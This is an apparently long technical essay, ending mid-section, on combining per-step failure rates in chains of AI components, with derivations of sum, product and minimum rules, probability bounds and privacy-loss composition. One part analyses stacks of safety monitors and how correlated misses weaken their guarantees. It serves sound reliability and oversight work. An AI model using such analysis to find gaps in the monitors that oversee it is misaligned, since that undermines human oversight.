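# Combining per-step safety figures in chains of AI components: when to add, when to multiply and when to take the weakest link

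## From network paths to chains of AI components

Many AI systems are chains of components. For example, one model summarizes a document for a second model, which decides what to do and calls a tool, and a monitor may inspect the result before anyone sees it. Developers usually test these components one at a time, so each has its own figure, such as the share of inputs on which it fails, but users care about the figure for the whole chain. A composition rule is a formula that computes a value for the whole from the values of the parts. Network engineers have used three such rules for decades, and AI developers now apply the same three, often without justifying their choice.

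### How routing values a path

A data packet usually crosses a network over several links in turn, and that sequence of links is its path. Routing means choosing among the possible paths. Links are easier to measure than whole paths, so engineers rely on path metrics, which are rules that compute a path's value from the values of its links alone.

If the three links of a network path delay a packet by 10, 25 and 5 milliseconds, the total delay is 40 milliseconds. If the links deliver 99%, 98% and 99.9% of packets, and losses on each link are independent of losses on the others, the packet's chance of arriving is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.999, or about 96.9%. If the links can carry 100, 20 and 50 megabits per second, the path can carry 20, because all the traffic has to pass through the link with the lowest capacity.

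The standard classification of these patterns comes from Wang and Crowcroft, in *Quality of Service Routing for Supporting Multimedia Applications*. For a path p whose links have the values d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, the rules are:

- additive rule: d(p) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ
- multiplicative rule: d(p) = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ
- weakest-link rule: d(p) = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Wang and Crowcroft call the last of these "concave". "Weakest-link rule" is plainer, and it also covers the opposite case, where the link values are risks and the path's value is the largest of them. In their scheme, delay, jitter (variation in delay) and cost are additive, and the path's bandwidth is the minimum across its links.

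Loss probability fits none of the formulas directly. A packet is lost if any link loses it, so the loss on a path is 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ). Wang and Crowcroft instead use the probability of successful transmission, which does multiply. *Quality of Service Routing*, a short overview of the field by Curado and Monteiro, lists loss rate itself among the multiplicative metrics. Read literally, that would give a path of two links that each lose 10% of packets a loss rate of 1%, which is lower than that of either link alone. If the losses are independent, the true figure is 19%.

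The rule for combining each quantity has a physical reason. Delay adds because the packet waits on one link and then on the next. The strength of cryptographic keys follows the bottleneck, as Somasundaram and Baras point out in *Solving Multi-metric Network Problems*, because an eavesdropper needs to break only the weakest key on the path. *Weighted NetKAT* (2026), which presents a programming language for verifying networks, pairs each quantity with its own algebra on the same principle. Along a path, latency and information leakage add, reliability multiplies, and bandwidth and security level take the minimum.

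The right rule for combining link values also depends on what the path value is meant to express. *Routing Metrics Used for Path Calculation in Low-Power and Lossy Networks* (Vasseur, Kim and colleagues, 2012) defines a message format for networks of small wireless devices. A field in the header specifies whether to add the link values, multiply them, or take their maximum or minimum. One of the link metrics is the expected number of transmissions needed to get a packet across the link. Adding these numbers gives an estimate of the total transmissions for the path. A designer who mainly wants to avoid bad links can instead take the maximum of the same numbers.

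Some quantities have no composition rule. Wang and Crowcroft consider a mixed score, bandwidth divided by the product of delay and loss probability, and warn that it may have no simple composition rule. For example, suppose two links both have bandwidth 10, delay 1 and loss 0.1, so that each scores 100. Joined together, they have bandwidth 10, delay 2 and loss 0.19, for a score of about 26. Now replace one of them with a link of bandwidth 100, delay 10 and loss 0.1, which also scores 100. The joined score drops to about 4.8. The path scores differ more than fivefold even though every link scores 100, so no formula can calculate the path score from the link scores alone. An overall "safety score" that blends several properties of a model has the same problem.

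### From links to steps

A pipeline is a chain of components in which each receives the output of the one before. The components may be models, tools (ordinary programs such as a database query or a payment service) or monitors, which inspect what passes through and can block it. Each component's turn is a step. A step corresponds to a link in a network, and the pipeline corresponds to a path.

The hazard-lookup system in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) is a small pipeline of this kind. A user enters a chemical substance. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) website, a second captures the page as images, and a third reads the images and returns the official hazard codes. The case study tests only the third agent, on saved copies of the pages, so its figure measures that step alone and by design excludes every case in which the first agent opens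 the wrong page.

Researchers have already applied network models to chains of AI components. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) models the possible pipelines for a task as paths through a directed graph, in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In *Trust-Aware Routing for Distributed Generative AI Inference at the Edge*, Nguyen and Elmroth (2026) also run a routing algorithm. Their nodes are devices that each perform one stage of a request, and their edges are possible handovers. Their model covers chains of different models and tools, but they evaluate it on a single large model split across devices. The design draws on all three rules: the algorithm adds latencies, multiplies the devices' trust scores to get a chain's reliability, and excludes any device below a minimum score before searching for a path. Nguyen and Elmroth acknowledge that devices may fail together,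 but assume that failures are independent given the trust scores to keep the model tractable.

The analogy is imperfect because a network link is supposed to deliver the packet it received, whereas a model rewrites its input. The third step of a pipeline therefore works on material that the first two have made. Milder versions of this problem occur in networks. *Spatial Composition of Metrics* (Morton and Stephan, 2011), the Internet standard for estimating a path from measurements of its parts, lists ways the estimate can differ from the "ground truth", the value for the complete path. Test packets may stop just before an exchange point and start again just after it, leaving the exchange point unmeasured. Traffic may change size along the way. Losses may also share a cause, as when a fire in one tunnel cuts the cables of several networks at once. Each of these problems has a counterpart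 in a pipeline whose components were tested by different teams on different data.

### What a per-step figure can be

The most common figure is a failure probability, the share of inputs on which a step does something its developers have defined as a failure. The definition matters because a safety failure may not show in the final answer. For example, an agent might book the right flight after reading someone else's mail. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* defines its losses over an agent's whole trace, the record of what the agent did along the way, while task accuracy depends only on the output.

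A privacy loss limits how much a step's output can reveal about any one person in the data. It is an amount that the steps use up, like cost in a network, and a step can have a positive privacy loss even when nothing has gone wrong.

Trust labels are not always numbers. Somasundaram and Baras give the example of Pretty Good Privacy, an encryption program whose users mark one another's certificates as unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted or fully trusted. The last three form a scale, but "unknown" has no place on it, so a chain that contains both an unknown and an untrusted certificate has no obvious weakest link. Labels can also be sets. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that use tools, in which each piece of data carries a set of permitted uses for each kind of destination. When several pieces are combined, the result keeps only the permissions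 that all of them share.

Severity measures how bad a failure is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) weight each rule violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0) and score a task by its worst violation, which applies the weakest-link rule by taking the maximum. They report separately how often an agent breaks the rules. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average. Zhang (2026) notes in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* that rules for the probability of an error do not carry over to its size. A small misreading early in a pipeline can vanish or grow, depending on what each later step does with it.

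### Chains that must hold and stacks that must miss

Combining the steps' failure probabilities requires knowing whether the whole pipeline fails when any one step fails or only when all of them do.

The hazard-lookup system is an all-must-hold chain, a pipeline that fails if any one step fails. A wrong page, an unreadable capture or a misread code is enough to give the user wrong safety information. In a textbook chapter on reliability, Hillier writes 1 for a component that works and 0 for one that does not, and observes that such a system's state is both the product and the minimum of its components' states. Multiplying and taking the minimum therefore give the same result for a single run, but they give different results when success rates between 0 and 1 replace the ones and zeros.

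An all-must-miss stack is a set of monitors that lets a harm through only if every monitor misses it. For example, if a system has a filter on the user's request, a second filter on the model's answer and a human reviewer behind both, dangerous instructions reach the user only if all three miss them. If the monitors fail independently, their failure rates multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten redundant techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that they fail independently.

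Reliability engineers have long had names for these arrangements. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, describes a series model, in which the system fails as soon as one component does, and a parallel model, in which the system survives the loss of a component. It also describes an intermediate model, in which at least r of n components must work. A majority vote among three AI models is an example, with r = 2.

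The wiring diagram alone doesn't show which arrangement applies. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, consider two agents that work side by side on the same input. If the task needs both outputs, the reliabilities multiply, so two agents that are each right 90% of the time give 81%. If one correct output is enough, the figure is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%, provided there is some way to tell which output is correct. Monitors that inspect an answer one after another look like a chain in the diagram, but a bad answer gets through only if all of them miss it.

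### What it takes to guarantee something end to end

An end-to-end guarantee is a bound on the risk of the whole pipeline that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. An estimate is weaker, since it can sometimes be too optimistic and still be useful for planning. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) multiplies the success rates of agents along a chain to get such an estimate. It notes that independence is an idealization, since agents share training data and ways of failing, and that the result is a planning tool, not a guarantee.

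Zhang proposes stating each guarantee's kind, trusted components and assumptions, and treating anything outside the guarantee as "measured, not guaranteed". Zhang also separates guarantees about a single output from statistical ones, which limit the failure rate over many requests. A 5% bound on a pipeline's failure rate is statistical, so it does not certify any particular answer a user sees.

The assumptions behind a component's safety claim must also be passed on with the component. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a customer who buys a model whose safety claim rested on the developer's own oversight and controls. The customer doesn't get these with the model, so the claim no longer applies. The paper proposes that developers ship each safety claim with the conditions of use under which it holds and the duties it places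 on whoever builds the model into a larger system.

### Four steps and three answers

In an example pipeline for customers' written requests, a reading model works out what the customer wants, a planning model decides what to do, a tool call carries out the decision in a database, and a writing model composes the reply. Tested separately, the reading model fails on 2% of inputs, the planning model on 1%, the tool call on 0.5% and the writing model on 3%. Any one of these failures harms the customer, so this is an all-must-hold chain. Multiplying the four failure rates, as one would for a stack of independent monitors, gives three in a hundred million, which is far too low because the writing model alone fails on 3% of inputs.

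The three routing rules give more sensible answers, though not the same one:

| Rule | Calculation | Risk for the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2% + 1% + 0.5% + 3% | 6.5% |
| Multiplicative, on success rates | 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.97) | 6.36% |
| Weakest-link | the largest of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 3% | 3% |

All three figures are for the same event, that at least one step fails. Over 10,000 requests, they correspond to 650, 636 and 300 failures. The company that runs the pipeline could publish any of the three in its documentation and cite a respectable formula for it, but that doesn't settle which one it may promise to users.

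## What the sum, the product and the minimum each say about the same risk

For the pipeline that handles customers' requests, the sum, the product and the minimum gave failure rates of 6.5%, 6.36% and 3%. Any of these could be the true figure, because the steps' failure rates don't show how many failures fall on the same requests. Out of 10,000 requests, the reading model fails on 200, the planning model on 100, the tool call on 50 and the writing model on 300, a total of 650 failures. If each failure hits a different request, 650 requests go wrong. The number drops to 300 if all the other failures fall on requests where the writing model also fails.

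These failure rates are marginal, meaning that each is averaged over all of a step's inputs, whatever happened at the other steps, so you can't tell from them which failures coincide.

### The range that the step rates allow

Suppose an all-must-hold chain has n steps with marginal failure rates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The probability that at least one step fails then satisfies

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one step fails) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

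The lower end holds because the pipeline fails whenever its worst step fails, so it fails at least as often as that step.

The upper end is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The proof starts with a list of every step failure in a large number of runs. Each failed run adds at least one entry, so there are at least as many entries as failed runs. Dividing both counts by the number of runs shows that the sum of the step failure rates is at least the pipeline's failure rate. The bound is capped at 1 because no probability can be higher. It holds for any dependence among the steps because the proof makes no assumption about how their failures are related.

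The pipeline's risk can reach either end of this range. Let each run be a random point on a circle of circumference 1, and each step have an arc as long as its failure rate. A step fails when the point lands in its arc, so it has the right marginal rate wherever the arc lies. If all the arcs start at the same place, the longest contains the others, so the failures are nested and the risk equals the largest p. If the arcs lie end to end and their lengths add up to at most 1, they don't overlap, so the failures are mutually exclusive and the risk equals the sum. If the lengths add up to more than 1, arcs laid end to end cover the whole circle and every run fails. Sliding the arcs from one arrangement to the other produces every risk in between.

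Statisticians call the two ends the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and usually state them for successes. If the steps succeed with probabilities s₁, …, sₙ, the chance that all of them succeed lies between max(0, s₁ + … + sₙ − (n − 1)) and min(s₁, …, sₙ). Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove a more general version for conditional events, such as "the tool call succeeds, given that the request needs one". They show that every value between the bounds is coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit or a loss. When the lower bound is above zero, they reach it by assigning each event's full failure probability to the case where it alone fails, and zero to any case with two or more failures, which is the end-to-end arrangement of arcs.

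The multiplicative rule gives 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ), which always falls inside the range because independence is one way the failures could be related.

If the company that runs the customer pipeline knows only the marginal rates, it can promise an end-to-end risk of at most 6.5%. The 6.36% holds only under independence or some other condition that the company can't confirm from those rates, and the 3% is the best case. The guaranteed figure is only 0.14 percentage points above the figure for independent steps. In general, that difference is at most half the square of the sum, so it is small whenever the sum is small.

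### One hundred steps at 1%

The three rules give very different figures for long pipelines. If each of 100 steps fails 1% of the time, the additive rule gives a risk of 100%, the multiplicative rule gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, and the weakest-link rule gives 1%.

If each step in a 100-step chain fails 100 times over 10,000 runs, there are 10,000 step failures, or an average of one per run. This total is the same under all three rules, but the number of failed runs depends on how the failures are spread. The sum applies when every run has exactly one failure, so all 10,000 runs fail. The minimum applies when the same 100 runs fail at every step and the other 9,900 have no failures. The product applies when the steps fail independently, in which case about 3,660 runs have no failures, 3,700 have one and 2,640 have more than one.

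The additive rule gives no useful guarantee here, because no pipeline can fail more than 100% of the time. A developer who wants one has to learn something about how often the steps fail together or make each step much more reliable. If each step failed 0.01% of the time, for instance, the sum would drop to 1%.

### The same rules in fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. It therefore needs a formula for the truth of "A and B" when A and B are each partly true. Logicians use functions called t-norms, short for triangular norms. A t-norm T combines two numbers between 0 and 1 into a third and satisfies four conditions:

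- T(x, y) = T(y, x), so the order doesn't matter.
- T(x, T(y, z)) = T(T(x, y), z), so the grouping doesn't matter.
- T(x, y) ≤ T(x, z) whenever y ≤ z, so raising an input never lowers the result.
- T(x, 1) = x, so combining a statement with a fully true one changes nothing.

These conditions are also reasonable for a rule that combines success rates. Under the last one, for example, adding a step that never fails leaves the pipeline's value unchanged.

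The three best-known t-norms are the minimum, min(x, y), the product, xy, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(x + y − 1, 0). Applied to success rates, they are the three routing rules. Applying the Łukasiewicz t-norm to success rates is the same as adding failure rates, because if x = 1 − p₁ and y = 1 − p₂, then x + y − 1 = 1 − (p₁ + p₂).

All three belong to one family, the Frank t-norms, which have a parameter λ. Setting λ to 0 gives the minimum, 1 gives the product and infinity gives the Łukasiewicz t-norm. For any other value, the formula is

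T(x, y) = log_λ(1 + (λˣ − 1)(λʸ − 1) / (λ − 1))

As λ grows, the result falls continuously. For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it starts at 0.9, falls to 0.832 at λ = 0.01 and 0.81 at λ = 1, and approaches 0.8. The three routing rules are therefore points on a continuous scale of dependence.

The additive rule, which corresponds to the Łukasiewicz t-norm, can give risks for different parts of a pipeline that can't all be true at once. Suppose three steps each fail half the time. The rule gives any two of them a combined risk of 100%, meaning that they never both succeed. This is possible for one pair but not for all three pairs at once, because three mutually exclusive successes can't each have a probability of one half. Gilio and Sanfilippo prove that using the minimum or the product for every pair and for the whole triple is always coherent, and show by a counterexample that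 the Łukasiewicz t-norm can be incoherent. Each sum is still a valid upper bound on the risk, but developers shouldn't read the sums for overlapping parts as a joint forecast.

### Stacks of monitors

For an all-must-miss stack, let m₁, …, mₙ be the monitors' individual miss rates. The joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that all the monitors miss together, satisfies

max(0, m₁ + … + mₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(m₁, …, mₙ)

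The upper end holds because any case that gets past the whole stack also gets past its best monitor. The stack reaches that end if every case the best monitor misses also gets past all the others. The lower end follows from the union bound. The stack catches a case if at least one monitor does, so its catch rate is at most the sum of the monitors' catch rates. With good monitors, the lower end is normally 0, because it is possible that no case gets past all of them.

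Suppose a filter on the user's request misses 10% of harmful cases, a filter on the model's answer misses 20% and a human reviewer misses 5%. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If we know only the individual rates, we can guarantee only that the joint rate is at most 5%, which the reviewer would achieve without either filter. Individual miss rates alone never show that adding a weaker monitor to a stronger one reduces the risk. For the ten redundant safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, we can guarantee only that the probability of all ten failing is at most one in ten, compared with one in ten billion under independence. That guaranteed figure is ten times the failure probability of the single technique, which is 0.01.

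The guarantee for a stack of monitors is the smallest of their individual risks, which is the strongest monitor's, whereas the weakest-link rule uses the value of the worst step.

| | All-must-hold chain | All-must-miss stack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible risk | Largest failure rate | Sum of the miss rates minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative |
| Risk under independence | 1 minus the product of the success rates | Product of the miss rates |
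| Highest possible risk (the guarantee) | Sum of the failure rates, up to 1 | Smallest miss rate |

### The same correlation has opposite effects

Failures often share a cause. A badly scanned document, for instance, may confuse several models at once. For two steps with success rates s₁ and s₂, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact effect:

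P(both succeed) = s₁s₂ + ρ × √(s₁(1 − s₁)) × √(s₂(1 − s₂))

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two outcomes. It is 0 if the steps are independent and positive if they tend to succeed or fail together. Replacing the success rates with miss rates gives the chance that two monitors both miss, with the same ρ. In both cases, a positive ρ makes the true chance higher than the product. Multiplying therefore overstates the risk for a chain, where the product is the chance of a good result, and understates it for a stack of monitors, where the product is the chance of a bad one.

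For the same failure rates and correlation, multiplying is off by the same number of percentage points for a chain and a stack, but the error is proportionally far larger for the stack because its risk is much smaller. If two components each fail 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, the risk is 16.3% in a chain, where multiplying gives 19%, and 3.7% in a stack, where multiplying gives 1%. If they each fail 1% of the time, the same correlation lowers the chain's risk from 1.99% to 1.69% but raises the stack's from 0.01% to 0.31%, about thirty times the product. The more reliable the monitors in a stack are, the more the claim for the stack depends on a measured joint miss rate.

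Negative correlation has the reverse effect, but failures of reliable components can be only slightly negatively correlated. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, their correlation can't go below about −0.11, the value at which the failures never coincide. The chain's risk is then 20%, compared with 19% for independent failures.

### Calibrated steps and a miscalibrated total

Some agents report a confidence for each step. These confidences are calibrated if steps reported at 80% confidence, for example, succeed 80% of the time. Multiplying them seems like a natural way to get a confidence for the whole run.

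Lin and colleagues use a fair coin to show why multiplying calibrated confidences can fail. Suppose an agent's two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, but the agent succeeds in 50% of runs. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the agent never succeeds. These success rates, 50% and 0%, are the upper and lower Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

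With more than two steps, even knowing every pairwise correlation isn't enough to work out the chance that they all succeed. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the first step succeeds if the first coin lands heads and the second step succeeds if the second coin does. If a third step succeeds when the coins match, all three succeed in a quarter of runs, but if it succeeds when the coins differ, all three never succeed together. In both cases, each step succeeds half the time, every pair of steps is independent, and the product of the three success rates is one eighth.

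### A product that is always exact

There is a way to multiply that needs no independence. A step's clean-prefix rate is its failure rate given that every earlier step succeeded. If c₁, …, cₙ are the clean-prefix rates, the chain rule of probability gives

P(all steps succeed) = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

The formula applies whenever a clean run up to each step is possible, because only then are all these rates defined. Counting requests shows why it is exact. If the failures in the customer pipeline are mutually exclusive, 9,800 of the 10,000 requests are still clean after the reading model, 9,700 after the planning model, 9,650 after the tool call and 9,350 after the writing model. The product is 9,800/10,000 × 9,700/9,800 × 9,650/9,700 × 9,350/9,650. Everything cancels except 9,350/10,000, which leaves a risk of 6.5%. If the failures are nested instead, the planning model and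 the tool call never fail after a clean start, and the writing model fails on 100 of the 9,800 requests that reach it cleanly. The formula then gives a risk of 3%.

Clean-prefix rates can be very different from marginal rates. In the 100-step pipeline with mutually exclusive failures, the first step fails in 1 run out of 100. The second fails in 1 of the remaining 99, and so on, until the last step fails in every run that reaches it cleanly. The last step therefore has a marginal rate of 1% but a clean-prefix rate of 100%.

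The rate a test measures depends on which inputs the step receives. Testing the step on correct inputs gives something close to its clean-prefix rate, provided those inputs resemble what the earlier steps pass on when they succeed. Testing it on a sample of everything that reaches it in operation gives its marginal rate.

An upper limit on the clean-prefix rates also limits the failure risk of the whole chain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves a version of this for language models that reason in steps. If each step fails with probability at most ε whatever came before it, a chain of n steps fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 5%, that is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. By the chain rule, the limit on each step only needs to hold when no earlier step has failed. If each step's failure rate is known to be 5% only on average over all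 histories, the guaranteed limit for ten steps is the sum, 50%.

In a separate estimate that combines reasoning with document retrieval, Guo assumes that reasoning errors at successive steps are independent given what came before, but concedes that they may share a cause, such as prompt structure or overlapping training data, and calls the result approximate. A shared cause doesn't invalidate the guarantee based on ε, as long as the limit on each step holds.

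### How wrong the ordinary product can be

Developers often have only marginal rates, so it is useful to know how far their product can be from the truth. Lin and colleagues bound the error by the gaps between marginal and clean-prefix rates:

|P(all steps succeed) − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)| ≤ |p₂ − c₂| + … + |pₙ − cₙ|

We can prove this by replacing the clean-prefix rates in the exact product with marginal rates, one at a time. Each replacement changes the product by that step's gap multiplied by the remaining factors, none of which is above 1. The first step has no gap because nothing comes before it. In the customer pipeline with nested failures, the gaps are 1, 0.5 and about 1.98 percentage points, so the bound is their sum, 3.48 points. The actual error is 3.36 points.

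Lin and colleagues also express each gap through a correlation:

pₖ − cₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all steps before step k succeed, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success at step k. If none of these correlations is negative, no step's clean-prefix rate is higher than its marginal rate, so the ordinary product never understates the chain's risk. This extends the two-step result to chains of any length. Lin and colleagues found positive correlations of this kind in some agent runs.

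If the product of an agent's reported confidences is far higher than its actual success rate, positive correlation between the steps can't explain the gap, because it would make the product too low. The developer should check the confidences themselves.

The bound works best for short chains. As a chain gets longer, clean runs become rarer and the last factor in the formula grows. For 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, a correlation of about 0.13 at every step pushes the bound above 1, which makes it uninformative. The gaps also become harder to estimate, because only about 13.5% of such runs reach the twentieth step without a failure. Out of 1,000 test runs, only about 135 can be used to estimate that step's clean-prefix rate.

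### Deciding what counts as a successful step

These formulas assume that the pipeline succeeds exactly when every step does. That assumption doesn't hold when an agent repeats a failed database query and gets the answer the second time, because a step failed but the run didn't. The sum of the step failure rates is still an upper bound on the run's failure rate if every failed run contains at least one failed step. The largest step failure rate is no longer a lower bound, since the agent may recover from those failures.

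Lin and colleagues consider one remedy, which is to count a step as successful only if the run can still end well afterwards. A failed query that the agent can repeat then counts as a success, and a step that meets its own goal but makes a later failure inevitable counts as a failure. In the example where the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, the first step now always fails because no run can end well. Its calibrated confidence is therefore 0, and the product is correctly 0 too.

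Lin and colleagues conclude that this definition removes the composition problem but requires labels that nobody can observe while the agent is running. Their conclusion is too strong, because in the example where both steps succeed on heads, the new labels are the same as the old ones. A constant confidence of 50% is still calibrated for each step, and the product is still 25% when the true figure is 50%.

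The new definition makes the failures nested, since a run that can no longer end well stays that way. The weakest-link rule is then exact, and the last step always has the highest failure rate. But the last step fails exactly when the whole run fails, so measuring its rate requires testing the pipeline from end to end.

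## Adding: failure budgets, privacy loss and doubt in an argument

The failure rate of an all-must-hold chain is at most the sum of its steps' marginal failure rates, however the steps depend on one another. But a team that tests its step alone rarely measures the marginal rate, because its test inputs seldom include inputs spoiled by earlier failures. The sum of separately tested rates can still be an upper bound on the chain's failure rate if the tests use the right inputs.

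### Sorting failed runs by their first failure

Every failed run has exactly one first failure. In the customer pipeline, that failure happens at the reading model, the planning model, the tool call or the writing model. These four cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up to exactly the pipeline's risk.

Step k fails first if all the earlier steps succeed and step k then fails. As before, let Rₖ₋₁ be the chance that all steps before step k succeed, with R₀ = 1, and let cₖ be the step's clean-prefix rate. Then

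P(at least one step fails) = R₀c₁ + R₁c₂ + … + Rₙ₋₁cₙ ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The inequality holds because no R is above 1. As with the product, upper limits on the clean-prefix rates are enough.

The formula doesn't include how a step behaves after an earlier failure. If the reading model misunderstands a letter, the run already counts as failed, whether the writing model then fails 3% or 90% of the time. The sum therefore remains a guarantee even when one error makes later errors more likely.

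A step's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives, even when every earlier step has succeeded. Suppose the company tests its writing model on plans written by staff and measures a failure rate of 3%, but the planning model's correct plans are terser and the writing model fails on 8% of them. If the other three figures are accurate clean-prefix rates, the pipeline's risk is 11.2%, well above the 6.5% the company calculated.

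A contract can prevent this mismatch by stating what a component assumes about its input and what it then guarantees about its output. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of contracts for AI agents, with a care-home robot as its example. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the rules, another checks that the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings, and a third supervises its movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Developers still have to measure the rates in tests, which Bensalem and colleagues warn is difficult for language models. An agent's steps depend on one another, so the usual formulas for margins of error don't apply. Developers must also measure the rates again whenever they replace the model.

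The sum is too high when failures coincide, and Bensalem and colleagues offer a correction that adds back the rate at which each pair of layers fails together. Their formula is wrong as a guarantee. If all three layers fail on the same 1% of runs, it gives a safety figure of 100% − 3% + 3%, or 100%, although 1% of runs are unsafe. A valid correction uses only neighboring pairs:

P(at least one step fails) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ − P(steps 1 and 2 both fail) − … − P(steps n − 1 and n both fail)

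Here the p's are marginal rates. The bound holds because, in any failed run, the number of failed steps minus the number of neighboring pairs that both failed equals the number of unbroken blocks of failures, which is at least one. For the robot, the corrected bound is 3% − 2%, or 1%, which is exact.

### Dividing a failure budget

A designer can also start from the total and divide it among the steps. If the pipeline may fail on at most 2% of requests, the designer might allow the reading model 0.6%, the planning model 0.3%, the tool call 0.1% and the writing model 1%. Each team can then work separately, and the pipeline will meet the 2% limit as long as every step stays within its share.

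Splitting a failure budget equally is simple but often expensive. If a step passes N tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N, so showing that a rate is below r takes about 3/r tests. Suppose a tool call and a writing model share a budget of 1.1%. A test costs one cent for the tool call and one dollar for the writing model, because a person has to read the model's replies. With equal shares, each step needs about 545 tests, for a total of $551. If the tool call gets 0.1% and the writing model gets 1%, the tool call needs 3,000 tests and the writing model needs 300, for a total of $330.

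This second split is the cheapest. If tₖ is the cost per test for step k and rₖ is that step's share of the budget, the total cost is the sum of 3tₖ/rₖ. This total is lowest when moving a little of the budget from one step to another saves nothing, so tₖ/rₖ² must be the same for every step. Each step's share is therefore proportional to the square root of its cost per test. When several pipelines could do the same job, an algorithm can search for the best pipeline and split together.

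The developer also needs to budget for the chance that the measured limits are wrong. If each of four measured limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 20%. To be 95% confident in the total, the developer needs 98.75% confidence in each limit.

A failure budget is hard to meet in a long pipeline. If each of 1,000 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the sum is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the developer would have to get each step's failure rate down to 0.001%, and showing that a step meets this rate takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. That may be feasible if the agent calls the same component 1,000 times, but 1,000 different components would need 300 million tests.

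### Privacy loss

A pipeline can leak personal information even if no step fails. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that sees how many of its employees are receiving prenatal care. If the count goes up on the day an employee takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess the reason for the appointment, even though the count itself seems harmless.

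Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to what an algorithm releases. Two datasets are neighbors if they differ in one person's data. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors x and x′ and every output y,

P(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = y)

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, and ε is its upper limit. With an ε of 0.1, including one person's data makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely.

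Suppose several algorithms run on the same data, each with its own independent noise. The probability of a particular series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the ratio for the series is the product of the separate ratios. It is at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × … × e^εₙ, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. The whole series is therefore private with ε = ε₁ + … + εₙ, a result called basic composition. This means a designer can budget ε. Steinke compares it to money, because giving more of it to one part of the system lets that part give more accurate answers but leaves less for the others.

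For 100 steps with an ε of 0.1 each, the total ε is 10. This is a weak privacy guarantee, because an output can be up to about 22,000 times more likely with a person's data than without it.

Steinke shows that basic composition can't be improved in general. If one person's data raises each of 100 counts by 1, and the algorithm adds noise from the symmetric Laplace distribution to each count, some outputs have a privacy loss equal to the full sum. But these outputs occur only if all 100 noise terms are positive, and the chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰.

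A slightly weaker definition leaves such rare events out. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors and every set G of outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ G) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ G) + δ

The δ works like a small failure probability. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, state the theorem known as advanced composition. For steps that are each εₘ-differentially private, the whole series satisfies the weaker definition for any δ above zero, with

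ε = √(2 ln(1/δ) × Σεₘ²) + Σεₘ(e^εₘ − 1)/(e^εₘ + 1)

For 100 steps at 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, this gives 4.80 + 0.50, or 5.30, instead of 10. An older, looser version of the theorem, with Σεₘ(e^εₘ − 1) as its last term, gives 5.85. The total is lower than the plain sum because the losses partly cancel. The loss at each step can range from −0.1 to 0.1 but averages at most 0.005. Over 100 steps, these averages add up to at most 0.5, and the random variation around them grows only with the square root of the number of steps. For 25 or fewer steps at these settings, the plain sum is the better bound.

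If the steps have their own δ's, those add, just as failure rates do. One hundred steps, each with a δ of 0.000001, together contribute 0.0001 to the total.

### Promises about the worst input and about the average one

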